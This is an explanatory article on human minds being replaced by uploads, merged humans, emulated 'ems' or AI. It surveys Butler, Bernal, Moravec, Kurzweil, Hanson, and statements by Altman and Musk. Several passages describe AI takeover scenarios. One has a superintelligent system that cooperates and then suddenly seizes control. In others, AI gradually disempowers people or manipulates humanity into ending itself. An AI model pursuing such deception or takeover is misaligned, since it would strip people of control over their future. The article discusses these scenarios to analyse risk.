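# The replacement of human minds by digital or artificial successors, and whether it would be gradual or abrupt

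## What it would mean for human minds to be replaced

Biological human brains have so far done nearly all the thinking behind human civilisation. Some philosophers, economists, roboticists and AI researchers expect digital or artificial successors to take over most of the world's thinking or most of the control over the world. These successors might be people who have exchanged their brains for artificial parts, copies of human brains running on computers, or machines that were never human. Replacement here means any process after which biological humans no longer do most of the thinking or hold most of the control, even if every living human is still alive and well.

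"Replacement" can also refer more narrowly to jobs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the expectation that machines will take over much of human work while people remain owners and consumers in a recognisable economy. If machines did nearly all the work, this would also count as replacement in the wider sense, although ownership might still leave humans in control.

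### Four kinds of replacement

In the gentlest case, people or their children replace their biological parts with artificial ones until little or nothing biological remains. It is a hard philosophical problem whether the people at the end are the same people who began, but no rival population displaces anyone.

A new population of minds could instead outgrow the human one. Humans would stay as they are, and could become a minority without any of them dying. Software can multiply as fast as someone supplies the hardware to run it. If one million digital minds doubled in number every year, they would outnumber today's roughly eight billion humans in thirteen years.

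Humans may also live on, numerous and comfortable, but lose control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call this permanent human disempowerment. They define it as humanity losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining that influence. Permanence is the harder condition to meet, because people routinely delegate decisions to pilots, pension funds and central banks without losing control, as long as they can revoke the delegation.

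*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humans could lose control without any machine gaining it, for example through a severe enough disruption to the food supply. The paper also reports a distinction the philosopher Adam Bales drew in 2024 between three ways AI might disempower people. It might actively exercise power over them (domination), which is the only one of the three that much resembles the robot conquests of fiction. It might also undermine their power to get what they want (incapacitation) or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement).

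Extinction, in the biological sense, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. It takes more explaining than the other outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors, because humans live all over the planet and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. They treat the irreversible collapse of civilisation as a separate outcome. A collapse does not count as replacement if it leaves no successor in charge.

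"Extinction" is also ambiguous, because writers disagree about who counts as human. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, sees no clear agreement among philosophers on what that term means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that on Bostrom's definition, a machine far more capable than any human could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction", because the machine would itself belong to humanity.

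In Salon (2023), Torres had already distinguished several kinds of human extinction. Terminal extinction means the species dies out forever. Final extinction means it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction means it has successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite outcomes, one the survival of *Homo sapiens* and the other its replacement by something better.

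All of these can happen in sequence. Some people might convert their brains, those who do might multiply until they outnumber everyone else, and the rest might lose their influence and eventually die out.

### Prosthesis, emulation and functionalism

A neural prosthesis is a device that takes over or restores a function of the nervous system. A cochlear implant, for example, picks up sound and electrically stimulates the auditory nerve, doing the job of inner-ear cells that no longer work. It leaves the brain as it was.

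Whole brain emulation is far more ambitious, and nobody has yet done it for a human. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the usual starting point, describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a complete record of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, might be enough, and that the builders would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought.

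An emulation reproduces the internal process that generates a system's behaviour, whereas a simulation need only reproduce the behaviour. Suppose a system's current state x(t) and input I determine its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal rule also matches f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

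*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a true emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A longer diary would not solve the problem. Sandberg and Bostrom count at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths (the strengths of the connections between neurons) in a brain, and fewer than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits in a recording of a whole lifetime. That is fewer than two bits per connection, too few even to specify which neurons it joins.

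Functionalists say such a model would have a mind if it were good enough, because they hold that a mind depends on how its parts interact and not on what they are made of. On this view, silicon that reproduced the right interactions would think and feel as a person does. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept that an emulation would talk and work exactly like a person and still doubt that it has any experiences. *Replication Ethics* (2017) adds that an emulation of a person's brain could be conscious and still not be that person. Much of the disagreement about replacement comes from these two doubts, since a world of successors without experiences would contain no conscious life, however much activity went on there.

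### Three things that can be gradual or abrupt

Writers who call the transition gradual may mean a change in one person's brain, in the make-up of the population, or in who holds control. These changes can happen at different speeds.

How quickly one person's mind would be replaced depends on the method. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a surgeon replacing a living brain a little at a time while the patient stayed awake. Emulation by present methods would be abrupt, because the biological life would end before the digital one began, with no halfway stage. Researchers can record activity in a living brain, but to map its wiring they must fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

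The population could change at a very different rate from an individual. If each conversion took an afternoon but few people wanted one, humans with ordinary brains might remain the majority for centuries. Digital minds could also outnumber humans within a couple of decades without any human brain having changed.

Control can follow yet another timeline. A small group of machines might seize it in a week, long before they were numerous, or people might lose it over generations. Amadori and colleagues find both scenarios among experts who expect humanity to lose control. Some describe a single superintelligent system that cooperates at first and then suddenly takes over, while others describe people slowly surrendering control as AI systems replace them across economic, political and social life. The slow version may have no identifiable date, because institutions such as parliaments can keep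 their formal authority after losing real influence.

This affects how people should count risks. Let E be any permanent loss of the kind Sienicki and Sienicki discuss (extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment) and let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Gradual disempowerment can fall entirely within the last term. Anyone who estimates the danger from catastrophes alone assumes, usually implicitly, that this term is zero.

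### Speed, consent and violence

The speed of a change does not show whether people agreed to it. A country's ministries, banks and courts might each hand one more kind of decision to software every year because the software makes fewer mistakes. After sixty years, nobody could take any of those decisions back, even though no citizen had ever wanted that result and nobody had used force. On an island of two thousand adults, everyone might freely ask their doctors, after long debate, to scan them and run them as emulations, and the doctors might finish in a weekend.

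Violence and suffering need not occur together either. Torres considers a superintelligence that kills everyone without their consent, but instantly and without warning, so that nobody suffers. In another of Torres's cases, the machine persuades everyone to stop having children, and the species dies out over about 120 years. If the arguments were good and nobody was coerced, someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes would have no objection. But Torres supposes that the machine has a superhuman gift for social manipulation, and agreement won by manipulation is worth much less than agreement reached in open debate.

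Some people would object to replacement even with real consent. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. With replacement by successors, someone could likewise approve of every step and deplore the resulting world, or welcome that world and condemn how it came about.

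### The main scenarios

Five scenarios cover most of what people have proposed or feared. Many successionists, who think it would be good for artificial minds to take humanity's place, favour the handover scenario.

| Scenario | Who the successors are | How they come to prevail | What becomes of biological humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-by-part conversion | People with artificial brains | One person after another chooses artificial parts | Those who decline become a minority |
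| Copied minds | Emulations of particular people | They multiply faster than humans and do more of the work | They live on, outnumbered |
| Handover | Artificial minds that were never human | Humans deliberately transfer control | It depends on the terms and on whether the successors keep them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Artificial minds that were never human | People and institutions delegate one task after another until they cannot reverse it | They live on without influence, at least for a time |
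| Takeover | Artificial minds that were never human | They seize decisive control against human wishes | Subjection or extinction |

Any of the five could happen quickly or slowly. A takeover might follow decades of quiet preparation, and a government could sign a handover in an afternoon.

### From Butler to the transhumanists

The idea that machines could succeed humans is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had been reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He asked what sort of creature would follow humans as the dominant one on earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

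Butler predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need them to feed, repair and reproduce them. He conceded that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, which would remove the reason he gave for their kindness. He proposed destroying every machine immediately. If readers thought this impossible, he wrote, that only proved that their servitude had begun and that they had acquiesced in it. Commentators still argue over whether he meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory, but the letter recognisably describes humans losing power slowly and without violence.

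*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about machines that evolve, follows the theme through the next sixteen years. By 1865 Butler had reversed his earlier view and was describing machines as extra limbs, so that humans and their tools formed one developing creature. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he worried that machines would make bodily strength so unimportant that the human body would degenerate. George Eliot went further in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator foresees machines that repair and reproduce themselves, human extinction, and a planet full of activity as intricate as human language but without consciousness. A functionalist would doubt that such a planet is possible, at least if the machines worked internally as human minds do.

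Several writers link Eliot's generation to the computer age. Critical Posthumanism, a website on the history of these ideas, names Nikolai Fedorov, H. G. Wells and the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal among the forerunners of transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology with technology. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces its roots much further back, to a desire for new capacities that Bostrom considers as old as the species.

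In the 1980s and 1990s, roboticists and programmers took up the subject and made it more specific. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and described how a living person might join them. By 1994 Robin Hanson, now an economist, was writing about how copied brains would affect an economy. Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that economic incentives and arms races made a machine takeover almost inevitable. His forecast resembles Butler's, but without the expectation that the machines would treat people kindly. Moravec and the transhumanists made a more basic change to Butler's idea by offering people the hope of becoming their successors instead of only being displaced by them.

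## The view that humans would turn into their successors part by part

On this view, replacement would be a long series of medical and technical improvements. Each would restore or extend some function, the person would choose it, and whoever woke up afterwards would feel like the same person. If every step met those conditions, the whole change could be peaceful.

### From spectacles to a brain in a cylinder

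J. D. Bernal, one of the forerunners of transhumanism, worked out such a series in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). It starts with tools. An ape-like ancestor who picked up a stone was briefly adding a foreign object to its body. Clothes and spectacles made the additions permanent, though they stayed outside the skin. Bernal thought the decisive step would come when people put artificial parts inside living tissue. He had little regard for the body parts these would replace, and wrote that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in food.

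He told the rest as a fable, in which an eminent physiologist eventually breaks his neck or wears out his body and must give up either the body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive on fresh blood and connect its nerves to instruments so that it can sense and act. Other people might reach the same point more slowly, by using spare nerves for new purposes such as detecting radio waves or infra-red light. If the first patients found life tolerable, people might normally have the operation after 60 or 120 years in an ordinary body, spent on dancing, poetry and love. The transformed person would be a short, rigid cylinder containing a brain in circulating fluid, with artificial organs to feed it and a set of periscopes, microscopes and jointed limbs.

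The brain in the cylinder is still biological, but later in Bernal's sequence synthetic parts take over memory and reflexes and then replace individual brain cells. He believed this would not break the continuity of consciousness. The original human inheritance would dwindle until it disappeared or survived only as a curious relic. The change might be as gradual and imperceptible as the first appearance of life. Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

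The change would be gradual for the species but much less so for each person. Bernal compared the main operation to the chrysalis stage of an insect and admitted that it would be rather unpleasant. Like many transplant patients, the physiologist in his account consents because he would otherwise die. His choice is real, but it is weak evidence of what healthy people would want.

A far milder version of his opening case has since happened. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. *The Merge*, Vance's profile in LIFE magazine, reports that a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, which directs movement, so that he could move a cursor by thinking. He worried only that a mishap would hurt his mother, and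 he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. The device reads his brain but replaces none of it. He chose it, it restored something he had lost, and nobody doubts that he is the same man.

### The robot surgeon

Moravec described how the brain itself might go. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an essay he adapted from *Mind Children*, began with a disappointment. A very long life would lose much of its point, he thought, if people spent it watching their own machines make discoveries they could not follow. Genetic engineering would not help enough, because people would still think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second. A brain transplant into a robot body would leave human intelligence as limited as before. He therefore looked for a way to get the mind out of the brain, and imagined an operation on a patient who stays fully conscious:

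1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and recording the pulses that pass among the neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, using the scan and a general understanding of how human brains work. A computer beside the bed runs the program on copies of the signals that the real tissue is receiving.
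3. Surgeon and patient compare the program's output with the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two match almost perfectly.
4. The patient presses a button. Electrodes in the hand now override the normal signals of nearby neurons and feed in the program's output instead. When the patient lets go, the tissue takes over again. The patient can switch back and forth, and should feel no difference.
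5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue goes on reacting, but its output has no effect.
6. The surgeon removes the idle cells, lowers the hand a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer.

Eventually the skull is empty, and the patient has never lost their train of thought. The surgeon lifts a hand out of the skull, and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens the eyes of a new body.

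Moravec also estimated how powerful the computer would have to be. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each updated ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each update. That makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 and got 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Supercomputers passed that speed early this century, but nobody has built anything like the surgeon's hand. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, called the procedure a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind".

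The button lets the patient refuse at every layer, which makes the procedure unusually respectful of consent. But it is a weaker test than it looks. A few seconds of switching would not expose a fault that appeared only in grief, or in a language the patient was not using. The patient also judges the result with the rest of the brain, which receives the same signals either way, so the patient would report no difference even if the program felt nothing. The test also leaves open whether the patient survives the procedure.

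Even so, critics of the procedure have trouble saying which step does the harm. The first layer is a poor candidate because people lose more tissue than that to strokes and surgery and remain themselves. The last layer is no better, because by then the computer is doing nearly all the thinking. A critic can answer that many unnoticeable changes may add up to a large one. But if each program matches the tissue it replaces, as the surgeon intends, there are no differences to add up. The remaining questions are how good the match is and whether functionalists are right that matching the interactions is enough.

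### An artificial part that outgrows the rest

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected people to add artificial thinking capacity to their brains without removing any brain tissue. The artificial part would keep improving and eventually do most of the thinking, while the biological part stayed much the same. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted human-level AI by around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers by around 2045.

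A small addition could come to dominate quickly. Suppose it starts with 1% of the brain's capacity and doubles every year. After t years its share of the combined mind is

0.01 × 2ᵗ / (1 + 0.01 × 2ᵗ).

This is about 1% at the start, 56% after seven years, 91% after ten and more than 99% after fourteen. Someone at that last stage might see the death of their original brain as an injury they could recover from.

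They would be right only if what matters about them had moved to the nonbiological part. Processing capacity is a poor measure of whether it has. An accountant's computer does far more arithmetic than the accountant, but that does not make it most of the accountant's mind. If memories, attachments or consciousness stayed in the biological 1%, the person would die when it did, even if the rest kept running. Moravec's surgeon copies each piece of the brain before removing it. Kurzweil's merger would need some equivalent transfer, which growth in the nonbiological part does not provide by itself.

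### What Altman and Musk say about merging

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the idea a political argument. Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), reasoned that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He therefore thought a merge was probably the best case, with humans and machines on one team whose members all cared about each other. It might involve electrodes in the brain, or just very close friendship with a chatbot. The alternative he saw was for humanity to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do.)

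Altman believed the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These examples fit poorly with the hope that the change will be voluntary. In the same essay, he wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and found its algorithms very hard to resist, which sounds more like losing control than gaining an ability. His argument that merging would prevent a conflict between species also has a gap, because it would work only if no powerful AI remained separate from humans.

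Altman still describes a gradual merge. In his *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), it "happens slowly", some people decide to "plug in", and many others live much as they did before. In January 2026 he and his co-founders launched Merge Labs with $252 million to develop links between brains and computers. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company wants to use molecules and ultrasound, avoid implants in brain tissue, and think "in decades rather than years". According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, Altman has said he would not have anything implanted in his head, though he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer.

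Musk's position has changed more. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI* reports that in February 2017 he predicted a closer merger of biological and digital intelligence, which he said depended mostly on bandwidth, the speed of the connection between the two. He later told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that Neuralink's long-term aim was a symbiosis that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolising digital intelligence. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that in November 2025 he told Tesla's shareholders that within twenty years Neuralink might take an approximate snapshot of a person's brain and load it into a humanoid robot. This would be copying, with no gradual stage. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis called the promise bad science fiction.

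By July 2026 Musk sounded resigned. He said AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that he could see no way to stop it, so people should "enjoy the ride", according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026). The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), which summarizes the same interview, adds that he expects humans to have lost control within ten years. In October, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported him saying that humanity's role as a bootloader could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth. Altman had used the bootloader phrase for the fate he hoped people would avoid.

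Their dates make it hard to see merging as a way for humans to keep up with AI. If AI passes all of humanity around 2031, a brain snapshot in 2045 would come fourteen years too late, and Merge Labs is also working on a timescale of decades. Kurzweil's forecast has a similar gap of sixteen years. Merging could let people keep up only if something held AI back in the meantime.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers could relax these limits as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". Altman and Brockman don't say how human capabilities would grow, and they don't mention the merge. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that both men strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI.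 In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that wanting such limits was not a natural position for him. In 2017 he had written that the process probably could not be stopped.

### What the converted might become

Moravec's story continues after the patient wakes up. The new mind has a speed control, which the surgeon had set to "slow" to keep the program in step with the brain. The patient turns it up and thinks a thousand times faster. Before a falling object lands, the patient now has time to research the advantages of catching it. The patient also has time to become unbearably bored, and so edits the program to delay boredom. Longer trains of thought then require more short-term memory. Long-term memory has to grow too, since a month of events now feels like most of a century.

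Moravec thought that two copies of one person could live separately and later combine their memories, and he saw no reason why different people should not do the same. No mind could hold everything civilisation knows, so people would choose what to keep. They would often find someone else's skills better than their own, and he thought the incentive to swap would be "overwhelming". In the long run, he expected each mind to remember mostly other people's experiences. Fragments of many people would combine, separate and recombine, and life, death and identity would lose their present meaning.

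Each of these changes could meet the conditions that made the surgery seem acceptable: it adds an ability, the person chooses it, and the person afterwards feels continuous with the one before. Yet nobody recognisable might be left at the end. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) raises the related possibility that merging might reduce the number of separate persons. Its examples come mostly from fiction, such as a Greg Egan story in which a couple fuse into a single digital being, but Moravec's incentive to swap skills suggests one way it could happen. If all eight billion people fused in pairs, and the pairs fused in turn, 33 rounds could leave one mind without anyone dying in the usual sense.

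Bernal expected people to alter their bodies without considering the effects on their minds, and he thought this might wreck the whole organism or greatly improve it. He wrote that once minds were in close contact, "the very existence of the ego would be impaired". This did not trouble him much, because he thought people who had changed would want different things. But that is also a reason for caution, because a person who agrees to the first operation cannot speak for what the thousandth version of them will want. Such value drift could leave a whole civilisation with different values from those it started with.

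Moravec replies that people already change throughout their lives by picking up skills and attitudes from others. Someone who disliked the prospect could also leave the speed control on "slow" and refuse to share memories, but they would then live among minds that did a thousand years of thinking for each year of theirs.

### Who would get to convert

Torres doubts that most people would have the choice. Torres sets out this objection in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, which raises the questions of who will own the computers that digital minds run on and who will be allowed to join those minds. It argues that technology billionaires already wall themselves off from everyone else, and that a digital afterlife would not be for "the 99.9 percent".

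The companies say they intend the opposite. Merge Labs promises devices that are accessible to anyone. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI with electricity, which reached American households unevenly but changed ordinary life as it spread, and sets the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (an AI with broadly human-level abilities). These are statements of intent by people with a product to sell. More importantly, giving people access to an AI service would not give them access to conversion. It would also matter far more who owns the hardware, because a digital person who loses their computer stops running, while a household can get through a week without electricity.

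Falling prices are a better reply, but while they would eventually let the poor convert, they would not give them back an equal say. Moravec calculated that the cost of computing had been dropping a thousandfold every twenty years, and he expected personal computers to match the brain about twenty years after supercomputers did. In those twenty years, early converts who thought a thousand times faster would have 20,000 years of thinking time, and could have settled who owned what before everyone else arrived. Equal access would have to come early, probably through public provision or a limit on how fast the first converts could run.

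### People who decline

According to an essay in The Conversation, some people would reject enhancement on principle and call themselves the "real humans", even if it became as cheap and common as mobile phones. The essay compares them to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. Human rights and legal protections already exist, and something similar could continue for people who keep their biological brains. The essay's picture of the year one million still includes humans who look more or less like us, though fewer of them, along with trillions of artificial minds.

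Bernal imagined that scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change themselves and leave the rest alone. Science's need for talented recruits from the whole population and scientists' emotional attachment to the rest of humanity would hinder such a split, but he thought both would weaken with time. The majority, comfortable and free, might not object, and if they later realised that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act. If the two kinds could not share a world, the altered humans would be "obliged in self-defense to reduce the numbers of the others". He preferred that the altered humans leave for space and Earth become a human zoo, so well run that its inhabitants did not know they were being observed.

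Neither of Bernal's outcomes should count as peaceful to the people who declined conversion. Killing them is violent, and keeping them in the zoo depends on deceiving them. Bernal arrived at both outcomes even though he assumed that every convert had chosen freely, which shows that consent to one's own conversion does not settle what happens to anyone else.

Declining would also become harder over time. The first people to convert could judge the operation on its merits, but the last might have to convert or have no influence. The Nation quotes Kurzweil saying that someone who does not upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine humans keeping their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of people and machines. If that is correct, people who refused would give up a share of control even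 if they had a legal right to refuse.

The Amish comparison is therefore only partly encouraging. It shows that a powerful society can tolerate a small one that rejects its technology, but the Amish can vote, own land and go to court, and their neighbours think no faster than they do. According to The Conversation's essay, the most likely reason for biological humans to die out, apart from today's immediate threats, is a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts with other post-human species. Such contracts would bind only if someone could enforce them, so people who declined would need to secure their land, their votes and a share of the computing hardware while they were still the majority.

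## The view that copied human minds would take over the economy

The economist Robin Hanson has described a replacement of human minds that would take only a few decisions, whereas converting people part by part would take billions. Once one person's brain is running as software, anyone with the hardware can run another copy. In his scenario, most humans would never convert, and they would keep their bodies and property but lose their wages.

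Hanson set out the idea in an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and expanded it in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), about emulated minds, which he calls ems. Both works assume that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, and that they will do so before they can write equally capable AI from scratch. Hanson leaves open when this will happen and asks what ordinary economics predicts if it does.

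### Why wages would fall

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who already runs as software. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. She doesn't especially want more people like herself to exist, but she agrees if the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can practise law from its first day, so her decision depends mainly on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

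The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer pushes the wage down, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest level she will accept. Even if most ems refused to copy themselves on these terms, wages would still fall, because a few willing ems could supply the whole market, as long as there were too many of them to fix prices together. There would then be more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many of the previous lawyers would be out of work.

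Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who valued life even when it was hard. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human.

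Some invented numbers show how far a wage could fall. Suppose that:

- clients spend $120 billion a year on contract law whatever it costs, which at first pays a million human lawyers $120,000 each;
- an em does the same work as a human lawyer, and its hardware, power and cooling cost $20,000 a year at first;
- that cost halves every two years;
- making a copy is free, hardware is plentiful, and several competing ems will accept 10% more than their running costs.

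| Years after the first copies | Yearly cost of running a copy | Yearly wage | Lawyers that clients can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $22,000 | 5.5 million |
| 2 | $10,000 | $11,000 | 10.9 million |
| 6 | $2,500 | $2,750 | 43.6 million |
| 10 | $625 | $688 | 175 million |

Clients spend as much as before and get 175 times as many lawyers. Even at the top of Hanson's fourfold range, the wage after ten years would be $2,500, far too little for a human lawyer to live on. Plentiful hardware is the assumption most likely to fail early on. If hardware were scarce, its owners could charge more for it, and wages would fall only as fast as factories could build more hardware.

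The 10% margin would matter a great deal to the ems. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and reads Hanson as hinting at 50%. An em earning 50% above subsistence could spend a third of its income as it liked, while one earning 1% above would have almost nothing to spare.

Human wages might hold up in some jobs. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that services people value because a human provides them would stay scarce. Hanson accepts this possibility, and in one version of his model such jobs let human wages rise with the economy. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would sharply reduce labour's share of income, but wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter. Hanson's prediction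 of collapsing wages is therefore strongest for work that clients judge only by its results, such as drafting a contract.

### How fast the economy would grow

Factories can now build machines much faster than families can raise and train workers, so a shortage of workers limits growth. In an em economy, factories would make the workers too. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts this into a standard growth model in which output depends on labour, computers and other capital, with weights α, γ and β. If general technology improves at rate a, the human population grows at rate h and computer prices fall at rate p, steady growth in output is

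g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Once machines can do all human work, labour's weight, α, falls to zero and is added to computers' weight, γ. Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1% and h = 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. Growth then jumps from 4.3% a year to 45%, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If jobs that only humans can do keep a weight of 0.05, it doubles every 27 months.

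Hanson meant these figures to be conservative. *The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of one month and gives two arguments for it. The first is based on existing 3D printers, which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks.

The second argument is historical. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson divides the human past into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate:

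| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, from about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry, over the past few centuries | about 15 years | about 60 times |

He writes that after another jump of this size, the economy would double in a week to a month. He thinks human-level machines could cause such a jump because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. A technology that improved only farming or energy would affect a much smaller part of the economy.

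### Testing the extrapolation

The article's own numbers give a slower result, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. A range of one week to one month requires an industrial doubling time of about six years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, got that figure by fitting the data with a formula that lets one era blend gradually into the next. That fit points to a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But in the same paper Hanson also tries a plain sum of four growth curves, which fits almost as well and gives anything from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which first announced the result, gave a similarly wide range of one month to four years.

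He also tested each method on past data. Given only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The blended formula, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth.

The blended formula has also matched actual growth poorly since then. It predicts that the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when overall growth should be the average of the two rates, or one doubling about every 12.5 years. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the world economy took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, to double to $74 trillion.

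A larger problem is that the extrapolation rests on two transitions between human eras. The early figures are mostly estimates of population, converted to output by assuming that people lived near subsistence. A growth modeller commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal argument. Open Philanthropy reads the same history as continuous acceleration, with the economy doubling faster on average as it grew. If that is right, there is no standard jump to project forward. Hanson tried a simple curve of this kind, but it fitted much worse than the model he preferred and reached infinite output in 2004.

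The economist Bryan Caplan rejects even a yearly doubling of the economy. In a review of the book for Econlib (2016), he says there are hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws, natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Caplan's follow-up post for Econlib (2016), asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics told Mounk in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that clinical trials, for example, would hold up new drugs however quickly AI invented them.

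Clinical trials wouldn't slow the em economy, because ems don't need medicine. Hanson expects that economy to produce mostly computers, energy, cooling and buildings, so the main limits on its growth would be power, minerals and permission to build. These limits could easily lengthen its doubling time from weeks to years, but they are less likely to hold growth near its present rate once factories can make workers. A doubling time of a year or two is easier to defend than one of a month.

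### Humans as retirees

Humans would own everything when the em economy began, and Hanson thinks they could live on their investments much as retired people do now. Their share of total wealth would shrink, but the total would grow so fast that they would still get richer. If the economy doubled every month and someone's investments kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. A person with no investments would have no wage and no share in this growth. In 1994, Hanson therefore advised people to move their savings into assets such as mutual funds and property.

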